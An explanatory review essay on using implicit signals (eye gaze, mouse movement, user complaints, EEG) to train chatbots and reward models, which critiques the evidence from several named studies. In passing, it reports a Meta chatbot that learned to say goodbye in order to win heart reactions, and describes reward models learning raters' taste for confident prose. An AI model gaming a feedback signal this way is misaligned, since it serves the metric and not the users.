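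Milli and colleagues tried a compromise that ranked less hostile tweets higher when a user wanted several tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more content from their own side. The compromise relied on a value judgement, that less hostility is better, which came from neither the users' behaviour nor their stated preferences. Any way of balancing behaviour against stated preferences needs a similar decision about how much each should count.

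Explicit feedback can involve little thought, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up, while implicit feedback such as copying an answer is usually deliberate. A developer who wants considered judgements should therefore ask how much thought and effort a signal took, as well as whether anyone requested it. By that standard, a careful comparison of two answers is better evidence than dwell time, and a user's decision to rely on an answer may be better evidence than a quick thumbs-up.

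### The precedent of the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have argued for more than 25 years over whether the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures people's attitudes more accurately than self-reports do. In the test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words or pictures into four categories using two keys. In one round, for example, male names share a key with career words and female names with family words. In another, the names swap keys. Someone who is faster in the first arrangement presumably associates men more strongly with careers. Researchers have also used the test to study racial bias, which people may not want to report or may not know they have.

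#### Does it give the same result twice?

Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, combined 58 estimates of the correlation between people's Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores on two occasions, and found an average of 0.50. Scores were more consistent within a single session (0.80). With a retest reliability of 0.50, the test's correlation with a perfect measure of a stable attitude could be at most about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50). Averaging scores from four sessions would raise the reliability to 0.80 by the Spearman–Brown formula, but few people would take the test four times.

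Several other implicit measures were less reliable. Evaluative priming, which tests whether seeing one thing speeds up a positive or negative response to the next, had a retest reliability of 0.26. Greenwald and Lai give no reliability figure for MouseTracker, which records mouse movements while people choose.

#### Does it predict what people do?

Besides comparing the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with self-reports, researchers tested whether it predicted other things, such as how people treated members of another group. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis of 122 research reports, found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and measures of behaviour, judgement and physiological response. Self-reports averaged 0.361, but their correlations varied much more. They predicted less well on socially sensitive topics, where people may try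 to make a good impression. In 32 samples on behaviour between Black and White people, the meta-analysis found that the IAT was the better predictor.

Other estimates are lower or vary widely with study design. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found an average correlation of 0.079 between the IAT and 250 outcomes, so the test explained less than 1% of the variation. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found an average correlation of 0.37 in studies with features such as a close match between the implicit measure and the behaviour, and 0.02 in studies without them. They also found that most studies were far too small.

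#### How its defenders reply

Greenwald (2015) argues that small correlations can matter because a bias may affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. If a bias changed the outcome of 1% of decisions, it would change 10,000 in every million. This is a good reason to study a weak measure across a population, but not to believe one person's score over what that person says. Similarly, a company might learn something from a million users' eye movements without being able to tell which answer a particular user preferred.

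Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, argues that critics treat the test as if it measured something fixed, like height, when attitudes depend on context. If so, a low retest correlation could reflect real changes in attitude, but the correlation alone cannot distinguish them from measurement error. Jost's argument also weakens the claim that the test uncovers a deep, settled attitude behind what people say.

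Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, conclude that asking people is usually the better option. Moreau objected that a measure needs to be stable over time only when the trait it measures is stable. In *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’* (2025), Corneille and Gawronski accepted the principle but pointed out that researchers often use implicit measures to predict later behaviour, which requires some stability. They also knew of no evidence that implicit measures track passing states better than self-reports, many of which psychologists designed for that purpose. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, goes further and finds no evidence that the IAT measures a separate implicit attitude or adds usefully to predictions from self-reports.

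The meaning of “implicit” has changed. In 1995, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji described implicit cognition as the effect of past experience that people could not report. By 2017 they used the word to mean only that researchers had measured something indirectly, and they rejected the idea that indirect means unconscious.

Corneille and Gawronski limit their conclusion to tests like the IAT, so it doesn't show that gaze is worse than ratings. But they also warn that implicit measures and self-reports differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why they disagree, and they recommend making the two tasks as similar as possible. The same problem applies to Zhou and Kawabata's gaze study, which compared 20 seconds of free viewing with ratings the students gave later in a separate task. A fairer comparison would record gaze while people answer the same question about the same picture.

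The IAT's exception on race suggests that an implicit signal might be more trustworthy when people have a reason to hide their opinion. An annotator may not want to admit finding a sexist joke funny, but most annotators have no reason to hide which of two explanations of photosynthesis they prefer.

### Why agreement with ratings can't show that gaze is better

Researchers usually judge a gaze signal by how well it predicts ratings or choices, as with the 64% accuracy for chatbot answers in IFLLM. This test suits a developer who wants a cheap substitute for ratings. It can't show that gaze is less biased than ratings, because a signal that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce every error in them.

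Suppose ratings pick the truly better answer 80% of the time. The table compares four imaginary gaze signals.

| Gaze signal | Picks the better answer | Agrees with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Right 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the ratings | 75% | 65% |
| Matches 70% of ratings, whether they are right or wrong | 62% | 70% |
| Always matches the ratings | 80% | 100% |

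A researcher who looked only at agreement would rank a perfect copy of the ratings above a signal that was always right. They would also prefer the signal that is right 62% of the time to the one that is right 75% of the time. (The 65% comes from 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, since the two agree when both are right or both are wrong.)

Training on ratings causes the same problem as testing on them. Random mistakes in the ratings largely average out, but if raters chose wrong answers because those answers sounded confident, the model will learn to treat the eye movements of people reading confident prose as a sign of quality. Testing it on more ratings from the same people would not expose the error.

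The GREAT and OASST-ETC studies used other people's judgments, which helps only a little. This stops a reader's last glance at their own choice from inflating the score, but raters who share a preference for lists or a confident tone will make many of the same mistakes.

Researchers sometimes count disagreement, as well as agreement, as evidence for implicit measures. Zhou and Kawabata took the gap between gaze and ratings as a sign of a bias that the ratings had missed. But if agreement shows that gaze works and disagreement shows that it detects something ratings miss, no result could count against gaze. When the two measures disagree, researchers need independent evidence to tell which is wrong.

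### Evidence that could settle a disagreement

#### Correct answers

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check both ratings and behaviour against it. Hosking and colleagues did this for explicit feedback by checking crowdworkers' reports of factual errors. For gaze, researchers could show annotators pairs of answers in which only one contains a known error, then test whether a model can pick the right answer from gaze in the cases where the annotator's label was wrong. They would have to train the model on known answers instead of ratings, or it would learn the raters' mistakes.

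OASST-ETC, GREAT, IFLLM and the study of AI-generated images all evaluated gaze against human preferences. Joachims and colleagues came closer to an independent standard by checking clicks against separate relevance judgements, but those judgements were still other people's opinions.

Correctness cannot settle questions of taste. It also says little about the many pairs in which both answers are right and one is clearer.

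#### Choosing again

For matters of taste, researchers could ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with explicit choices, about a third of which changed within three days, but did not record gaze. A study that did both could look at cases where someone chose answer A but their gaze pointed to B. If they chose B more than half the time when asked again, gaze would have been the better guide. If they switched in 40% of these cases, compared with 30% of cases where gaze and choice agreed, the original choice would still be the better guess. Gaze would then help identify doubtful labels but would not justify reversing them.

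Repeating the question doesn't expose a stable bias, so this test would have to accompany a check on accuracy wherever accuracy matters.

#### Judgement after reflection

Researchers could also give people more time, information or arguments and then ask them to reconsider. This comes closest to what system 2 represents in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but few researchers have tried it. Milli and colleagues asked participants what they wanted to see, but each person had to answer several questions about roughly 20 tweets, leaving little time to reflect on each one. The researchers acknowledge that fatigue may have affected the answers.

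Reflection can also backfire, as it did for the students who had to explain their feelings before choosing a poster. Giving annotators more facts is probably safer than asking them for reasons. An annotator who learns that a quotation in one answer is fake has good reason to change their mind.

#### What happens later

Wilson and colleagues could show that reflection had led students to choose posters they were less happy with because they asked them about the posters weeks later. Later outcomes are useful evidence because first impressions matter less once people have lived with a choice. Studies that compared the IAT with behaviour also used an outside standard, and on average self-reports predicted that behaviour better.

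For chatbots, continued use may be the wrong outcome to predict. The hearts on Meta's chatbot predicted it, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can keep returning to a product that does them little good. Better evidence of a useful answer would be whether the code ran, the recipe worked or the user had to ask the same question again. The gaze studies of chatbot answers did not follow readers long enough to measure such outcomes.

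## Does implicit feedback improve the models trained on it?

A signal that predicts preferences only slightly better than chance could still be useful for training if a developer had enough of it. Researchers have tested this with gaze, mouse movements and users' complaints by training one model with the signal and another without it, then comparing the results. They usually report an improvement, but it is harder to tell whether the signal caused it.

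### The DPO loss

Several of these experiments use DPO. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [change(chosen) − change(rejected)])

change(answer) = log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model in training writes the answer when given the prompt, and π_ref is the same probability for the frozen reference copy. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how much a given change matters. If we treat β × change as an answer's score, σ gives the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would pick the chosen answer.

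Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both changes are 0, σ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in brackets becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.63.

The DPO loss does not account for how strongly a person preferred the chosen answer. Researchers can use gaze data to determine which answer is labeled as chosen, or add a gaze-based term to the loss. They can also leave DPO unchanged and use gaze data as input to a separate reward model.

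### Using gaze to choose the preferred text

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data to build preference pairs, then trained a language model on them with DPO. The task was controlled sentiment generation, in which a model must write text with a given tone, such as positive. They concluded that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal for tuning language models.

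With this approach, the gaze data replace the preference label. If they identify the wrong text as preferred, DPO trains the model towards it, as it would with a mistaken label. The task is also easier to define than a preference between chatbot answers, because most readers would agree on how a positive text differs from a negative one. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues criticised the method as specific to one task and dataset, and proposed a more general method called GazeReward.

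### GazeReward

GazeReward adds synthetic gaze data to a reward model. A frozen model, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, predicts eye-movement measures for each word of a prompt and answer. One version predicts only total reading time, and another predicts up to five measures, including first fixation duration and the number of fixations. A small neural network converts these numbers into the format the reward model uses for words. The reward model receives them either as a separate block before the text or added to the representation of each word. It learns to score answers from ordinary preference labels.

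Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared each version with a reward model trained on the same labels without gaze data. The table shows how often the models scored the preferred answer higher.

| Starting model | OpenAssistant, text only | With gaze (best version) | HelpSteer2, text only | With gaze (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
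| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Picking the best version after seeing the test results exaggerates the gains somewhat. The test sets were also small (416 and 364 pairs). But all 30 combinations of model, dataset and gaze features beat their text-only baselines, so the improvement is probably real.

#### What synthetic gaze cannot contain

The improvement can't come from the raters' unspoken reactions, because the predictor never observed the raters. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same two answers, and Ana prefers the first while Ben prefers the second. The predicted eye movements are identical for both of them. In symbols,

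P(Ana picks A | text, synthetic gaze) = P(Ana picks A | text)

Anything calculated from the text alone adds no information about Ana beyond what the text contains. A good enough reward model could calculate the same numbers from the text.

A reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs is far from that ideal, so the synthetic gaze numbers could still help it. The predictor learned from real readers which passages tend to slow people down, and rejected answers may contain more awkward passages. This fits the OASST-ETC finding that synthetic gaze differed between chosen and rejected answers. If this explanation is right, GazeReward benefits from general knowledge about reading, much as it might benefit from a readability score.

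The gains could also have little to do with gaze. GazeReward includes trainable layers that the baseline lacks. In the version with a separate block, that block grows with the length of the text, which might make length easier for the model to use. The baselines were also weak, especially on HelpSteer2, where random guessing would score 50%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the text-only models scored between 41% and 51%, and the best gaze versions scored about 58–60%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a gain of more than 40% for Mistral on this test, but that is a relative increase from a score below chance.

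Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could replace the predicted gaze with random numbers in the same format to see how much the extra layers contribute. They could also replace it with each word's length and rarity to see whether a model of eye movements adds anything to these simpler measures. The main experiments compare only models with and without gaze.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the reward model, leaving that to future work. Their results therefore show that the model predicts preference labels better, but not whether using it in training would improve a chatbot's answers.

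### Adding a gaze term to DPO

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (*AlEYEgnment*, 2025) used recordings of real readers to train a language model to recognise grammatical sentences. The recordings came from 38 people and covered 153 pairs of sentences, each pair made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. Each person read only one sentence from each pair. In training, they used the grammatical sentence as the chosen answer and the ungrammatical one as the rejected answer.

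The method adds a gaze term to the DPO loss:

total loss = DPO loss + α × similarity × gaze distance

Similarity measures how alike the model's internal representations of the two sentences are, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gaze distance measures how differently people read them, using features such as rereading time and the rate of backward eye movements. α sets the weight of the whole term.

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The term adds 0.18 to the loss if people read the sentences very differently (a gaze distance of 2), but only 0.045 if they read them almost the same way (a distance of 0.5). The recordings are fixed, so training can reduce the term only by lowering the similarity, and the pressure to do so is strongest for the sentences that people read most differently.

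The gaze term is a distance, which is never negative, so it doesn't show which sentence is better, and that information still comes from the label. Gaze can at most show how different the sentences are to a reader, and this measure is noisy because it compares two people. A slow reader and a fast reader could produce a large distance for two equally easy sentences. Bondar and colleagues randomly matched readers 20 times for each pair of sentences, which reduces the effect of any one unusual match.

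The trained models were tested on new sentences without any gaze data. The table gives accuracy on sentences similar to those in training and on a less similar set.

| Training | Similar sentences | Less similar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with similarity but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with similarity and gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

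Ordinary DPO made the original model worse, perhaps because 153 pairs were too few. The full method scored 7.6 points higher than ordinary DPO on similar sentences and 12.1 points higher on the others. About half of each gain came from the similarity term alone, so the best estimate of the benefit of gaze is 4–6 points.

Even this estimate may be too high. Using gaze replaces a uniform weight with weights that vary between sentence pairs, but it may also raise the average weight, which would push all the sentences apart more strongly. Tuning α reduces this concern, but a better control would shuffle the gaze distances among the sentence pairs. If the shuffled version worked equally well, the benefit would come from the strength of the extra term and not from what readers did.

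Bondar and colleagues also added synthetic gaze for another 30 pairs. This made almost no difference compared with the closest version without it (76.15% against 76.24% on similar sentences). The test was limited because the synthetic data included only counts of eye movements, not durations.

The experiment is still the best evidence here that real gaze data can improve a trained model, but its task was narrow. People reliably slow down or go back when they meet a grammatical error, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's answer slowly might be either interested or confused.

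### Eight small models trained with mouse and gaze data

In a test with actual chatbot answers, Chang and colleagues used the IFLLM recordings to predict which of two answers each worker had preferred, then trained language models on the predictions. The eight models had roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters and ranged from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Qwen3 4B. The researchers first trained each model to imitate all the answers in the dataset, then trained this starting model on preference pairs from one source at a time.

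GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, scored the starting and trained models' answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the average results across the eight models.

| Source of the preference pairs | Gain in score | Trained model won | Starting model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' own labels | 0.11 | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Predictions using gaze | 0.11 | 48.7% | 46.7% |
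| Predictions using mouse and gaze | 0.19 | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Predictions using mouse | 0.35 | 53.5% | 42.0% |

Mouse data produced almost three times the gain of text alone. The standard error of each gain was about 0.05, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could explain the much smaller gap between text alone and mouse and gaze data combined. Mouse data produced a larger gain than text in six of the eight models and a smaller one in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B.

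#### Why did the workers' own labels do so badly?

Predictions from mouse movements trained better models than the choices they were meant to predict. This seems odd because the predictions matched those choices only 63% of the time, and the model that made them had learned from workers' labels.

The comparison is unfair because Chang and colleagues used different training objectives for the workers' labels and the predictions. They used ordinary DPO for the labels and rDPO, a variant that can give more influence to confident predictions, for the predictions. Both objectives included an added term that rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely. The workers had not said how sure they were, so a near guess counted as much as a firm preference. Chang and colleagues take the poor result as evidence that confidence matters, and they may well be right. But it doesn't show that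 mouse movements reveal preferences better than asking people does.

The predictions might also have reduced the effect of some careless choices. To test this, the researchers could apply rDPO to the workers' labels, using the confidence rating the workers gave with each choice.

#### Better predictions, worse training

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised prediction accuracy from 62.7% to 64.2% but reduced the training gain from 0.35 to 0.19. The 64% accuracy and the near tripling of the training gain appear together in the paper's abstract, although they come from different versions of the reward model.

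Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with gaze learned from noise in the webcam data. The difference in accuracy may also be partly due to chance, since it is only about ten pairs out of 695. A small improvement in predicting labels is poor evidence that training on a signal will produce a better chatbot.

#### The human check

Because a language model judged the answers, the results partly reflect its biases. Models trained with mouse data wrote shorter answers than the starting models, averaging about 203 versus 229 on the paper's length measure. Brevity can't fully explain their gains, because the models trained with gaze data wrote equally short answers and gained much less.

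Chang and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to check the results on 30 questions, with two people judging each answer. The check covered only Llama 3.2 3B and left out the version trained with mouse data alone, which had the best results. Workers scored the model trained with mouse and gaze data 0.38 higher overall than its starting model. For the model trained with text predictions, the change is −0.05 in one table and −0.41 in another. The second figure seems to come from a separate question that asked workers to compare the answers directly.

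The paper presents this as support for the automatic judge. But it lists the judge's gain on the same 30 questions as 0.47 for both models, so the workers saw a difference that the judge's overall scores did not show.

#### New answers need new recordings

The IFLLM reward model can't score an answer that nobody has read, because it takes mouse or gaze data as input. In RLHF, a language model generates many new answers during training, so a developer would have to show each one to a person and record their behaviour. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using the reward model only to label existing pairs.

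Synthetic gaze avoids the problem because a predictor can generate it for any text, but synthetic gaze contains no information about an individual reader. A developer could instead use recordings to label a large set of pairs, then train an ordinary text-based reward model on those labels.

### Learning from complaints

Users' follow-up messages are easier to interpret than their eye movements. Someone who replies "That's too long, just give me the code" has identified a fault and said how to fix it, without being asked for feedback.

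#### WildFeedback

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned feedback in users' messages into preference pairs. They started with 148,715 multi-turn conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. About 13% of the conversations contained at least one sign.

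GPT-4's classifications of satisfaction agreed fairly well with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower for dissatisfaction (0.50), which is the more important signal for this method.

The answer that provoked each complaint became the rejected answer in a preference pair. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to match, which became the chosen one. The user never saw this new answer, so it is GPT-4's guess at what would have resolved the complaint.

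The researchers trained three small models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback prompts, for which GPT-4 had written two answers and picked the better one without any user feedback. The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test judged by a language model, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
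|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Training on WildFeedback raised the win rate by about 11 points on average, but training on UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's preferences, raised it by about 10. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require user feedback. In another version, each small model wrote both answers itself, and WildFeedback's average advantage over UltraFeedback was about 2.5 points. Some of that advantage could come from the prompts, since WildFeedback took them from real conversations and UltraFeedback took them from existing instruction datasets.

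The advantage was clearer on a test built from other users' complaints. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. When the judge was also given a summary of what the user wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. GPT-4 wrote those summaries and judged the answers, so it helped create both the training data and the test.

#### DRIFT

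*DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, has the model being trained write the chosen answer, so no stronger model is needed. The rejected answer is the one a user complained about. To get the chosen answer, the method gives the model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and prompts it for a better answer. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new answers for the next round.

DRIFT suits the available data because complaints are more common than praise. In the version of the dataset Wang and colleagues used, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. The researchers first trained every model on 491 cases where a user had complained and then been satisfied with a revised answer. They then compared DRIFT with SPIN and iterative DPO. SPIN uses answers that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. In iterative DPO, the model writes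 both answers but receives the complaint only when writing the chosen one.

| Qwen2.5 7B after | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.7 | 37.7% |
| The 491 revised answers | 49.1 | 42.7% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 37.9 | 20.6% |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 48.9 | 41.2% |
| DRIFT, two rounds | 51.1 | 43.8% |
| DRIFT with all the complaints, two rounds | 51.7 | 46.6% |

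On AlpacaEval 2, more than half of DRIFT's nine-point gain came from the first 491 examples, which the other methods also used. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, nearly all of the gain came after those examples. Wang and colleagues argue that DRIFT works better than iterative DPO because a model's own good and bad answers become too similar as training continues, leaving little to learn from. Using a real answer that a user disliked as the bad answer keeps the two different.

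Another explanation is that the rejected answers came from ChatGPT, while the chosen ones came from Qwen2.5, a newer model. DRIFT may have worked partly by pushing Qwen2.5 away from ChatGPT's older style, whatever users thought of it. SPIN pushed the model towards ChatGPT's answers, and its results became much worse. To test this, researchers could run DRIFT with ChatGPT answers that nobody had complained about. If it worked just as well, the complaints would not be the cause.

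Neither project tested its trained models with the people who had complained. Meta did test its models with users when it trained them on heart reactions, which is how it discovered that the models had learned to say goodbye. Shi and colleagues warn of a similar risk, since some users complain because a chatbot refused a harmful request. They told GPT-4 to keep its new answers safe, but acknowledge that this is not foolproof.

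### Brain signals

Brain recordings might seem a better way to detect reactions that people can't or don't report. Researchers have tried to learn a reward model from such recordings, but two projects from 2026 instead aim to use them to correct an AI system while it works.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 64-electrode caps to record the brain activity of ten people as they judged AI-generated images. Each person pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with each of 130 images. A model trained on the recordings predicted these answers with about 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

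That figure comes from unusually clear cases, because participants rated every image twice in a row and the researchers removed images with inconsistent ratings. Accuracy would probably be lower with the uncertain judgements included, yet a second source of information would be most useful for those judgements. The prediction target was also an explicit rating, so the result doesn't show that EEG detects anything the button press missed.

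The researchers then used the predictions to improve images. When the EEG signal suggested that the viewer was dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image generator generated a new image. The share of satisfactory images from GPT-4o's generator rose from 65% to 92%, and six other generators also improved.

The main comparison was with the first image, so the improvement includes the benefit of extra attempts. If every attempt had a 65% chance of success and people could reject failures, a single retry would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.35², or 88%. An ordinary "try again" button would offer the same benefit. The method could still be valuable for people who can't speak or press a button, the group the researchers most want to help, but all ten participants were healthy.

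A signal that identified the type of error would be more informative to a developer. In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean university, announced that its researchers and Microsoft Research Asia had found different EEG patterns when people watched an AI pursue the wrong goal and when they watched it pursue the right goal by an unexpected method. In principle, a household robot could use this difference to decide whether to put down a cup it is carrying or carry it another way. In simulations, an AI using both signals adapted faster when a person's goal changed, but the team has not yet shown the same benefit with a person guiding the AI through live EEG.

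Implicit feedback is even harder to decode during conversation. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) describes a pilot study in which estimates of mental workload followed plausible trends while people talked to an AI. Estimates of whether people agreed with the AI were less successful, partly because a classifier trained on one task may not measure the same thing in another.

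### Cost, consent and privacy

Collecting preferences through brain recordings takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues needed a laboratory session of about an hour and a half to obtain 130 judgements from each person, and participants also gave every judgement by pressing a button. Mouse movements and follow-up messages are much easier to collect because users produce them anyway.

The signals that are cheapest to collect are also easy to collect without users' knowledge. Users who don't want to give explicit feedback can ignore the thumbs-up button, but if they browse with a mouse, they can't avoid producing mouse movements. Asking for permission would remove the secrecy, but the users who agreed might not be typical. Users who complain to a chatbot do choose to write their message, but they may only want a better answer and not expect the company to train on what they wrote.

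Chang and colleagues obtained the workers' consent and an ethics board's approval. They didn't save the webcam video, and they removed workers' identities before publishing the data. A record of gaze could still be sensitive when combined with the text. If someone asks a chatbot about several illnesses and spends most of the time reading about one, the record may suggest a diagnosis they never mentioned.

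Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that synthetic gaze avoids such privacy concerns. The prediction models learned from recordings of volunteers, but a chatbot's users don't have to provide gaze recordings.

EEG carries a greater risk because a recording might reveal more than a person's satisfaction with an image. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding people's private thoughts or emotions without permission. Consent is particularly difficult because a person who agrees to share one reaction can't easily check what else a company might later learn to extract from the recording.
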